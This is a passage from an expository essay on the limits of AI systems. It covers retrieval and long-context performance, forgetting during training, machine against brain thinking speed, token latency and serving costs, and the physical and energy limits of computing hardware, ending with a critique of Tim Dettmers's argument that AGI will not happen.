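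The theorem can't be the main reason for these failures. When the researchers fitted vectors directly to the small test's answers, 12 numbers per vector were enough, yet models with thousands per vector did badly. Training a model on similar questions hardly helped. Current embedding models evidently make poor use of the space they have.

Other methods did much better on LIMIT, but each has a weakness. A standard keyword search came close to a perfect score, but its score fell by more than 89 per cent when the researchers replaced the items in the small version's profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions together, answered every question correctly. Running a model on a billion documents for each question would take too much computation, so practical systems often run a simpler search first and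 give the model only the best results. The model therefore can't use any document that the first search missed.

### Using what the context window holds

A language model uses the text in its context window through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the model computes a query, which works like a search request, a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the content. It compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token, using a scaled dot product, to get a score s for each. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

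weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / sum of exp(sᵢ) over all tokens

The result is the average of all the values, weighted this way. The model repeats this many times, in different layers and with different queries.

Attention returns a blend of the whole text, rather than one record as a database lookup does, so a longer text can dilute the part that matters. Suppose one token scores 10 higher than all the others, which have equal scores. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, that token gets 96 per cent of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 2 per cent in a text of a million. Training can widen the gap between scores, but the gap needed to keep the same weight on that token grows with the length of the text.

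Long texts also require a lot of computation and memory. The model compares each token's query with every earlier key, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model must keep the keys and values in memory, where they take up about 0.33 megabytes per token in the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. At that rate, a million tokens would need 330 gigabytes, nearly twice the memory of a B200, although the text itself is only about 4 megabytes. The model must read all the stored keys and values for each new token it writes, which would take about 40 milliseconds at the 8 terabytes per second of a B200's main memory. Some designs reduce these demands by compressing older text or by having some layers use only recent tokens, at the risk of losing a detail that turns out to matter.

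Even so, a model takes in text far faster than a person. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Long-context tests measure how well models can use what they have taken in.

A common test hides one relevant sentence, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and asks a question about it. In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can often find the needle just by matching words in the question, so they designed a test in which the question and the needle share few words. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. No matching word links the two, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Modarressi and colleagues found that models did well on short texts but much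 worse as the texts grew longer.

Researchers have tried to find out which step fails. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts the Dresden kind of test to texts of up to a million characters and requires the model to cite the sentences that support its answer. Some versions require two sentences, and in others the second sentence contradicts common knowledge. The paper attributes the failures to the search for evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that a long input lowers performance even when the model retrieves everything it needs. Both could be right, since a model can lose accuracy in finding the evidence and also in reasoning from it.

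Questions that combine several facts are harder because missing one fact can make the answer wrong. If a model finds each fact 90 per cent of the time, independently, it finds all five facts that a question needs only 59 per cent of the time. BABILong tests this by scattering simple facts through the text of books. In *CoRA-Bench* (2026), providing the full text instead of none raised accuracy on BABILong only from 15 to 31 per cent. On LOONG, which asks about sets of documents, providing the documents raised the share of fully correct answers from zero to 72 per cent. The evaluation used processors with only 24 gigabytes of memory, far less than a B200 has, so its results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. But they show that performance can vary greatly between tasks even when all the necessary information is in the context window.

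### Stored documents and learned skills

Having a document is different from having the skill it describes. Someone with a Finnish grammar and a dictionary can slowly translate a letter, but a fluent speaker does it without looking anything up. People apply a skill automatically, even when they would not have thought to consult a book.

A document in a language model's context window can sometimes replace training. In 2024, Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 a grammar, a word list and some example sentences of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Google reported that the model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. The model's weights had not changed, so it could not translate Kalamang this well in a new conversation unless it was given the material again. For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5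 no points for storing memories.

Further training can put new information into the weights, but the model may not be able to recall it in both directions. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. Given the celebrity, it named the parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. Models have little trouble with such reversals when the fact is in the context window. A search through files would work equally well both ways if the index covered both names.

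New training can also erase old skills, because a network uses the same weights for many skills. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add 1 to single digits. As it learned to add 2, it quickly forgot how to add 1. People forget things too, but learning to add 2 doesn't usually make them forget how to add 1. According to an influential theory from 1995, brains avoid the problem by storing new experiences quickly in the hippocampus and replaying them to the cortex, which changes slowly.

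Engineers can imitate this by mixing old examples into the new training data. Another method, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2017, protects the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. It trains the network to minimise

error on the new task + (λ/2) × sum of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the earlier training, Fᵢ measures how much the earlier task depends on it, and λ sets how strongly to protect old skills. One network trained this way learned several Atari games in succession, though it did not play them as well as separate networks trained on one game each. The method also makes the network less able to change as protected weights accumulate.

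In 2025, researchers at MIT trained a language model to write study notes about a passage and then update its weights from them. When it answered questions about the passages without seeing them again, its accuracy rose from about 33 to 47 per cent. However, it forgot earlier passages as updates accumulated. Google's Titans design, published around the same time, adds a memory network that adjusts its own weights as the model reads and changes most when the text is surprising. This resembles the memory module that Hendrycks and colleagues suggested. The leading chatbots of 2025 used a simpler substitute, saving notes about their users as text and adding them to the context window later.

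If engineers solved the problem of forgetting, machines could learn together in a way that people cannot. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical copies of a system could average the weight changes each copy learns from its own experience, so every copy would benefit from what the others learned. They also note that sharing records of experience has a limit, because a system that only observes another's actions may be unable to tell which results those actions caused, and so may not learn to make the same decisions well.

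## How much faster than a brain a machine could think

The usual argument that a machine could think much faster than a person compares their parts. Transistors can switch millions of times faster than neurons can fire, and light travels about three million times faster than the fastest nerve signals (3 × 10⁸ metres per second against about 100). It is tempting to conclude that a machine could think a million times faster than a brain. But the time a thought takes depends on how many steps must follow one another and on the delay of each:

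time = number of steps in sequence × delay per step

If a machine's parts are a million times faster than neurons, but it needs a thousand steps in a row to do what a brain does in one, the machine is only a thousand times faster than the brain. Steps done at the same time don't add to this count.

### Steps in sequence

A neuron takes a few milliseconds to collect its inputs and respond, and a person can start naming a picture in about 0.6 seconds. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that the brain must therefore do such a task in at most about a hundred sequential steps, though vast numbers of neurons can work at each step.

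A neuron's firing rate is a poor guide to how long a processing step takes, because one spike can be enough to pass on a message. For example, Zheng and Meister (2024) report in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that a single fibre of the optic nerve can mark when a visual feature arrives to within a millisecond.

A computer has to divide the work of one neuron into many smaller steps. Suppose a neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 5 milliseconds to respond, and a chip with a 2-gigahertz clock does the equivalent calculation. The chip can multiply all the inputs by their weights at once, but adding the products in pairs takes ten rounds. At four clock ticks per operation, the eleven operations take 22 nanoseconds, so the chip is about 230,000 times faster than the neuron. If it must first fetch the weights from main memory, which takes about 600 ticks on a B200, it is about 16,000 times faster.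 If it must then also send the result to another chip, which might take 5 microseconds, it is about 900 times faster.

Engineers can recover some of this. A program that knows which weights it will need can request them early, so that they arrive in time. But it still has to move all that data, and it cannot send a result before calculating it.

### What distance allows

A slow nerve signal, at 15 metres per second, takes 10 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. In that time, light travels

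3 × 10⁸ m/s × 0.01 s = 3 × 10⁶ m

or 3,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from Madrid to Helsinki. In optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, it travels 2,000 kilometres. A machine as large as a country could therefore exchange signals between its ends as quickly as a brain does, if its switches added no delay.

The faster a machine thinks, the smaller it has to be, because its signals have less time to cross it. To work like a brain but a million times faster, a machine would have to get signals from one end to the other in 10 nanoseconds. Light travels 3 metres in that time, and an electrical signal in a wire travels about 1 metre. A flat memory with one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would be too large, because a signal would take 28 nanoseconds to get from its centre to its edge.

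A thousandfold speed-up is much less demanding. It would allow 10 microseconds per crossing, enough for 2 kilometres of fibre, or for a shorter cable and several switches. Moving the data is harder. At Carlsmith's firing rates, a brain uses its synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ times a second. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster and read one byte each time would have to read 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ bytes per second. That would take the full memory bandwidth of 1,250 to 12,500 B200s, not counting the work of updating neurons. Such a machine would be expensive and need a great deal of power, but it would fit inside a large data centre. If a model this simple is enough to reproduce a person's abilities, signal delay and memory bandwidth therefore seem compatible with thought a thousand times faster than the person's, though a millionfold speed-up would need a very different machine.

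### The least time per token

For language models, it is possible to calculate a minimum delay. A model normally has to finish one token before it can start the next, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chips must read all the weights the model uses, and ordinary AI processors have to read them from main memory because their on-chip memory is far too small. Chips that share the work must also exchange partial results. So, leaving out the arithmetic,

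least time per token = bytes read / total memory bandwidth + communication delay

Suppose a model uses 100 gigabytes of weights for each token, spread evenly over eight chips that can each read 8 terabytes per second, as a B200 can. Reading the weights takes

100 GB / (8 × 8 TB/s) = 1.6 milliseconds

which would allow about 640 tokens per second. If the model has 100 layers, and the chips exchange results twice per layer at 5 microseconds each time, communication adds 1 millisecond. The total is then 2.6 milliseconds, or about 390 tokens per second.

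Eight B200s can do the arithmetic in about 6 microseconds, so faster arithmetic circuits would barely speed up this model. At one byte per weight, 100 gigabytes hold 10¹¹ weights, and each needs one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2 × 10¹¹ operations.

More chips would help only up to a point. Sixteen chips would halve the reading time and raise the speed to about 560 tokens per second. But even with unlimited memory bandwidth, the millisecond of communication would limit the model to 1,000 tokens per second, and adding chips usually slows communication. Reading the stored keys and values of a long text also adds about half a millisecond for 100,000 tokens, if the keys and values take up as much space as in the larger Llama 3.

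A model can write faster if it gets more than one token from each reading of the weights. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses together. If the large model produces three tokens per pass on average, the 390 tokens per second become nearly 1,200, before accounting for the time spent guessing. Models can also read a prompt much faster than they write, because all its tokens are known in advance and can be processed together.

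### Speed and cost

The chips' spare arithmetic capacity also makes serving many people at once cheap. In batching, the chips read each weight once and use it to calculate a token for every user in the batch. Each conversation still needs its own keys and values. The table continues the eight-chip example and assumes 1 gigabyte of keys and values per conversation and a price of $4 an hour for each chip.

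| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 390 | $23 |
| 32 | 330 | 10,000 | $0.85 |
| 256 | 150 | 39,000 | $0.23 |

A user who had the chips to herself would get tokens about 2.5 times faster than one who shared the chips with 255 others, but each token would cost about 100 times as much. Providers therefore tend to run their models well below the highest speed the hardware allows.

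Customers can also pay for more speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the usual speed for $60 per million output tokens, and guarantees large customers more than 80 tokens per second. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra costs $24 per million output tokens in Fast mode, twice what appears to be its standard price in OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. A moderate gain in speed therefore need not be very expensive.

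Batching slows some models more than others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only a few of its many parts, called experts. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* reports that the model has 1.6 trillion weights, uses 49 billion of them per token and writes 78.1 tokens per second. On sixteen chips like those in the example, with one byte per weight and 1 millisecond of communication, a single user could get about 720 tokens per second. But the users in a large batch need different experts, so the chips may have to read nearly all 1.6 trillion weights on each pass. That would take 12.5 milliseconds and reduce each user's speed to 74 tokens per second. The close match to 78.1 is partly luck, since providers choose their own chips, precision and batch sizes. Still, batching alone could explain a tenfold difference between a model's possible speed and the speed its users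 get.

### Measured speeds

In independent tests, leading models on ordinary AI processors mostly generate between 50 and 100 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured about 91 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and 50 to 54 for the older Claude Opus 4.5 at the three fastest providers. The quickest providers took 0.9 to 1.5 seconds to deliver the first token, whereas a person in conversation typically starts to reply about 0.2 seconds after the other person stops speaking. Newer models are not always faster. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5, with a fast mode at roughly 2.5 times the standard speed.

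Specialised chips can run a model much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. Each chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer and has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, so the model's weights can stay beside the arithmetic circuits, with successive layers on successive wafers (Er, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, 2026).

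Cerebras says one wafer has a memory bandwidth of about 21 petabytes per second, so reading 100 gigabytes would take about 5 microseconds. At 750 tokens per second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds. Unless GPT-5.6 Sol uses vastly more weights per token than the model in the example, most of that time must be spent on something other than reading weights, such as calculation and communication. Cerebras and Nvidia have since announced a system in which Nvidia's processors read the prompt, which can be done in parallel, and Cerebras's generate the answer.

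The figure of 750 tokens per second is a maximum and comes from the companies themselves. Er also reports that Ultrafast is 11 times faster than Claude Fable 5, based on speeds published by Artificial Analysis. That implies about 68 tokens per second for Fable 5 rather than the 91 measured in June, so such comparisons depend on when they are made.

The speedup is smaller for whole tasks than for writing tokens. In Cerebras's tests on GDPval, a set of professional tasks, Ultrafast finished 5.6 times faster than the standard service. If it wrote 14 times faster throughout, about 12 per cent of the original time must have gone to steps that faster writing does not shorten, such as running other programs. Cerebras also timed the 2,500 academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast took about 11 hours, an average of 16 seconds per question, while Claude Fable 5 took more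 than 78 hours, an average of 113 seconds. The two models ran in different software, so the chips may not explain the whole difference.

### How fast people think

English has about three words for every four tokens, so we can compare the speeds of people and models on one scale. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the reading speed below, 238 words per minute for non-fiction. The typing and speaking speeds come from Zheng and Meister.

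| | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Advanced typist, 120 words per minute | 2.7 |
| Comfortable narration, 160 words per minute | 3.6 |
| Silent reading, 238 words per minute | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, standard speed | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast | up to 750 |

At ordinary speeds, the models write about 15 to 25 times faster than a narrator speaks, and on specialised chips about 200 times faster. These advantages are large, but far smaller than a millionfold speedup.

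Zheng and Meister argue that people take in and act on information at only about 10 bits per second, and that the mouth and fingers are not what limits them. They count how many distinct outcomes a person can choose between in a given time, so picking one of 1,024 equally likely options every second would be 10 bits per second. An advanced typist produces 10 characters per second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second.

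Some of their examples need almost no movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 18 bits per second. Measured the same way as the typist, Claude Fable 5 produces about 340 bits per second.

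Slow neurons alone do not explain this pace. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person, and that the eye's light-sensitive cells can transmit more than a billion. They attribute much of the difference to people being able to pursue only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that having 1,000 thoughts in parallel would narrow the gap, and that it is "a deep mystery" why people cannot do this.

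By contrast, the eight chips in the example can carry on 256 conversations at once, and a model can try many approaches to a problem in parallel and compare the results. This helps with problems that divide into independent parts, but it does not speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

According to Xie and Alanwar, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit of 10 bits per second seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they believe carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei nonetheless called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). The objection matters for a machine that has to walk or catch a ball, but much less for intellectual work.

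Another limitation is that the estimates count only differences that change the outcome of a set task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the estimates also come from people acting through a natural body and a fixed interface. The result depends on the counting method. Zheng and Meister get 13 bits per second for spoken English by assuming one bit per character, but they also list a study of 17 languages that found 39. Their figures for recognising objects go up to 50. The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

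It also measures the choices that thinking produces, not the work that goes into them. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing one of 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or less than 0.01 bits per second. That is about a thousandth of a typist's rate, but it doesn't mean she is thinking a thousand times more slowly.

### Tokens and thoughts

Tokens per second are no better a measure of thought, because people can think without language. Xie and Alanwar review studies of people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language after brain damage but can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what other people believe. Some healthy adults who report little inner speech do worse on tests of verbal memory and rhyme, but equally well on other tasks.

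The amount of thinking behind a word or token also varies. A person may think for a minute before saying one word, so counting words would miss most of her thinking. A standard language model does about the same amount of calculation for a comma as for the number that completes a proof, and it can think longer about a hard problem only by writing more tokens. Counting tokens would therefore overstate how much thinking a long-winded model does.

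Current models can use far more words than a person would need for the same task, so their writing speed can overstate how much time they save. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5 wrote about 139,000 tokens, or about 104,000 words, for each task in one set of office work, and estimated that a task took it 28.5 minutes, including about 3 minutes of running other tools. A person would need nearly 11 hours to say that many words aloud, but a skilled worker would not use that many to think through the task. If she could do the same work in 28 minutes, the model would have saved no time despite writing faster.

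Counting sequential steps gives a fairer comparison. A neuron that needs 5 milliseconds per step can take about 200 steps in sequence each second. If Claude Fable 5 has 100 layers, it runs about 9,100 layers in sequence each second, or about 45 times the neuron's rate. A model of the same depth producing 750 tokens per second would run at 375 times the neuron's rate. But a layer may do more or less useful work than a step in the brain. For example, a layer can use the whole context window at once, and no single neuron has that kind of access to everything a person has read.

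Future models may not think in tokens. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while a model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. Xie and Alanwar cite models that pass such states directly from one step to the next, or reason in images, and do better on several tasks than models that write out their reasoning. If each step carried more information, a machine might need fewer steps and think faster on the same chips, though people would find its reasoning harder to check. The most useful measure of speed would then be how long a machine takes to complete a task to a skilled person's standard, including any time spent waiting for experiments or other people.

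## Energy, heat and the limits of computing hardware

A faster machine needs more power, and almost all of that power becomes heat that a cooling system must remove. Some of the resulting limits follow from laws of nature and apply to every possible machine. Others depend on how engineers make chips today, or on what companies can pay for electricity and buildings.

### The heat from erasing a bit

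In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer (not the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who measured human memory) argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

heat = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase at most

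20 / (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Erasing a bit produces heat because, as Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the laws of motion never bring an isolated system from two different states into the same one. If a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever it was before, information about its earlier value must remain somewhere. That information ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

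Landauer found that only logical steps that lose information must use at least this much energy, not every step, as von Neumann had guessed in the 1950s. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its output determines its input, and it has no minimum energy requirement. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, so with random inputs AND loses about 1.2 of the 2 input bits. Experimenters confirmed Landauer's limit in 2012 and a quantum version of it in 2018, according to *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021).

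Cooling the machine lowers the limit but doesn't save energy overall. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is 78 times lower at 4 kelvins than at body temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use up the saving by pumping the heat out into a warm room. The cold circuits that Good favoured could still help, because real circuits use far more energy than the minimum and some wires have no electrical resistance when very cold.

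### The fastest possible step

Quantum theory also limits how fast a computer can work. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E needs a minimum time to change into a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the old one. A computer with that energy can therefore perform no more than

2E / πħ operations per second

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applies this to a one-kilogram computer that could use all the energy in its mass, 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and gets 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. That is the energy of a 21-megaton bomb, so nobody should expect such a laptop.

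The biologist and mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in 1962, about a quarter as high for the same mass. Lloyd reports that critics said Bremermann had misread the uncertainty principle. The later theorem has a sounder proof, and it applies whether the computer works in parallel or in sequence. If designers spread the energy over more circuits, each circuit runs more slowly and the total number of operations per second stays the same.

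Neither limit prevents a machine from thinking at human speed or well above it. A bit with only 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the Landauer minimum at body temperature, could change 1.8 × 10¹³ times a second, about 9,000 times the rate of a 2-gigahertz clock. The machine must have this energy available but need not turn it into heat.

Heat becomes a problem much sooner. The most detailed brain emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which tracks individual molecules, needs 10⁴³ FLOP/s. One kilogram of matter at Lloyd's limit could do far more than that. But if each operation erased one bit at body temperature, the emulation would release 3 × 10²² watts of heat, more than 100,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

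### Computing without erasing

A machine could avoid the heat required by Landauer's principle by never losing information. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and since the inputs are still there, the gate can run backwards. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done using only reversible steps. The computer keeps a record of its work, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation in reverse, which clears the record without losing information. This takes more memory and about twice as many steps. Correcting errors still produces some heat, because the machine eventually has to erase its record of the errors.

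Reversible circuits also have to run slowly to save energy. An ordinary circuit charges a wire abruptly and loses about ½CV² as heat, where C is the wire's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. If the circuit instead charges the wire gradually over a time t, it loses only about

(RC/t) × CV²

where R is the resistance and t is much longer than RC. Taking ten times as long cuts the loss per step to a tenth. Ten such circuits side by side would then do as much work per second as the original, on a tenth of the power. This would make it cheaper to run many copies of a machine or to try many approaches at once, but it would slow down any single chain of reasoning. Reversible computing therefore does less for the claim that a machine could think much faster than a person than for the claim that it could do much more thinking in total.

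### Where a chip's energy goes

Present chips are far from Landauer's limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much more efficient chips could become. CMOS, the standard way of building circuits from transistors, turns most of the energy stored in a transistor into heat at each switch. The figures below come from this paper, except for the Landauer limit.

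| Event | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Switching one transistor, range for the lowest achievable | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation today | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Sending one bit across a chip today | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Reading one bit from main memory today | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

At these figures, reading a 16-bit number from main memory takes as much energy as about 500 arithmetic operations on it. The reason is the wires. A typical wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 × 10⁻¹² farads per centimetre, so at 0.7 volts, charging one centimetre of it takes

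½ × (2 × 10⁻¹²) × 0.7² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules

which is close to the figure for sending a bit across a chip. Transistors have become much smaller and need less energy to switch, but the capacitance per centimetre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022, and the distance across a large chip has not shrunk either.

In the eight-chip example from the discussion of speed, the chips read 100 gigabytes of weights to write one token for one user. Reading them takes about 4 joules at 5 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit, while the 2 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations take only about 0.03 joules. Batching reduces the energy per token for the same reason that it reduces the cost.

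Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. In the slides for his 2026 talk *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, the Stanford computer architect John Hennessy compares generations of Google's TPU, a specialised AI processor. From the second generation to the seventh, peak arithmetic speed rose 50-fold, but memory bandwidth rose only 12-fold.

### How much better chips could get

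Ho and colleagues calculate the energy needed to switch transistors and charge wires for one 4-bit operation. They think this takes between 30 and 3,000 switches, depending on how much control circuitry an efficient chip needs. They also give ranges for the voltage, the length of the wires and the energy of each switch, then draw thousands of random combinations from them. The middle of the resulting distribution is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

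If energy rises with the square of the number of bits, the estimated ceiling is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI processor at the time of the estimate, performed about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² per joule. The estimated ceiling is about 207 times higher. The ranges are wide, so the true ceiling could easily be five times higher or lower, which would leave room for a 40-fold to 1,000-fold improvement.

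Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubled every two years. The B200 does about 1.6 times as many operations per joule as the H100 at the same precision. If efficiency kept rising by 40 per cent a year, chips would reach a ceiling of 207 times the H100's efficiency in the late 2030s, about 16 years after the H100's release in 2022.

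This ceiling applies to one kind of chip. Even at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, each operation would use about 70,000 times the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit. Ho and colleagues deliberately leave out reversible circuits, analogue circuits, optical connections and chips that calculate inside their memory, any of which might do better. Nobody has yet shown that one of these could replace ordinary chips for AI, so the ceiling is a reasonable guide to the next decade or so, though not a good estimate of the physical limit.

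### Comparing chips with brains

Whether a chip is more efficient than a brain depends almost entirely on how much computing a brain does. The table gives the power that the processors alone would need to match a brain at several of the estimates discussed earlier.

| FLOP/s that match a brain | H100s, human speed | Chips at the estimated ceiling, human speed | H100s, 1,000 times faster | H100s, a million times faster |
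|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 7 W | 0.03 W | 7 kW | 7 MW |
| 10¹⁵ | 700 W | 3.4 W | 0.7 MW | 700 MW |
| 10¹⁷ | 70 kW | 340 W | 70 MW | 70 GW |
| 10²¹ | 700 MW | 3.4 MW | 700 GW | 700 TW |

At the lowest estimate of the brain's computation, an H100 is about three times as efficient as a 20-watt brain. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, the brain is 35 times as efficient as the chip, and at 10¹⁷ it is 3,500 times as efficient. A chip at the estimated efficiency ceiling would be more efficient than the brain at 10¹⁵. At 10¹⁷ it would need 17 times the brain's power with 16-bit numbers, but about the same power as the brain, 21 watts, with 4-bit numbers, if those were precise enough.

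The highest estimate is hard to reconcile with how little power the brain uses. If a brain did the equivalent of 10²¹ FLOP/s on 20 watts, each operation would use 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, enough to erase only about seven bits at the physical limit. Carlsmith's experts doubted that brains come so close to that limit, so a figure near 10²¹ probably reflects how hard it is to simulate neurons on digital hardware.

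### The power bill for speed

Suppose that matching one brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and that chips use 700 watts to provide it. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a brain would then need 0.7 megawatts, and one that thinks a million times faster would need 700 megawatts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to account for servers, networks and cooling, which brings the totals to 1.75 megawatts and 1.75 gigawatts.

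Many organisations could afford the thousandfold machine. At the prices Ho and colleagues used, $30,000 for an H100 and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its thousand processors would cost $30 million and its electricity about $1.5 million a year. Each year it would do a thousand years of thinking, so the electricity would cost about $1,500 per year of thinking.

The millionfold machine would need about as much power as the largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November 2026 the largest, built for Anthropic and Amazon at New Carlisle, had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Without cooling, which Epoch's figures also leave out, the millionfold machine would need roughly 1,250 to 1,450 megawatts on H100s. The largest site under construction,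 a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Newer chips would reduce the requirement. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2, a data centre that runs on them, to eventually supply the computing of 1.8 million H100s on about 1,530 megawatts, at a cost of $58 billion.

A company could therefore buy a million brains' worth of arithmetic, at least if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match one, but it could not turn that into one mind running a million times faster. Signal delay limits such a mind to about 3 metres across, and a data centre is hundreds of metres across. The silicon of a million H100s would fit, since it fills less than a cubic metre, but their 700 megawatts in a ball 3 metres across would be 50 megawatts per cubic metre. Pumped water removes about twice as much heat per cubic metre from the core of a typical nuclear power reactor, but it leaves at around 300 °C,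 and processors have to stay below about 100 °C. Chips at the estimated efficiency ceiling would produce only 3.4 megawatts, which would be much easier to remove, but light-speed delay would still leave no time for the queues and switches of a present-day network.

### Dettmers's case that AGI will not happen

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks hardware will stop progress much sooner. His argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) starts from the difficulty of moving data. A useful computer has to bring distant pieces of information together and then combine them. Smaller transistors make combining information efficient but help much less with moving it. He writes that a designer could easily put enough arithmetic circuits on a chip for 10¹⁹ operations per second, but no memory could supply them with data fast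 enough. He also considers the transformer, the design behind current language models, close to physically optimal, because it uses about the simplest possible methods for moving and combining information.

He next argues that few improvements to chips remain. He thinks performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features that engineers could add only once, such as faster memory, circuits specialised for multiplying tables of numbers, and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. His own research on low-precision models suggests to him that going below 4 bits would bring only trade-offs. He expects the gains from better connections between chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

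Dettmers also proposes a general rule that steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. Suppose each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the one before. While chips improved exponentially, developers could keep taking these steps at roughly steady cost. If chips stop improving, each step takes ten times as much money and power as the last. He concludes that there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". He thinks the same rule would apply to a superintelligence, so it could fill gaps in its abilities but not improve itself without limit.

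The energy figures show that the point about data movement is correct for present chips, but Dettmers overstates it. He writes that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. The delay in a plain wire does grow that way, but designers break up long wires with amplifiers, which makes the delay proportional to the length. He also says arithmetic circuits take up a trivial part of a chip, but in Hennessy's breakdown of a 2017 TPU they occupy 39 per cent of the area, compared with 44 per cent for memory.

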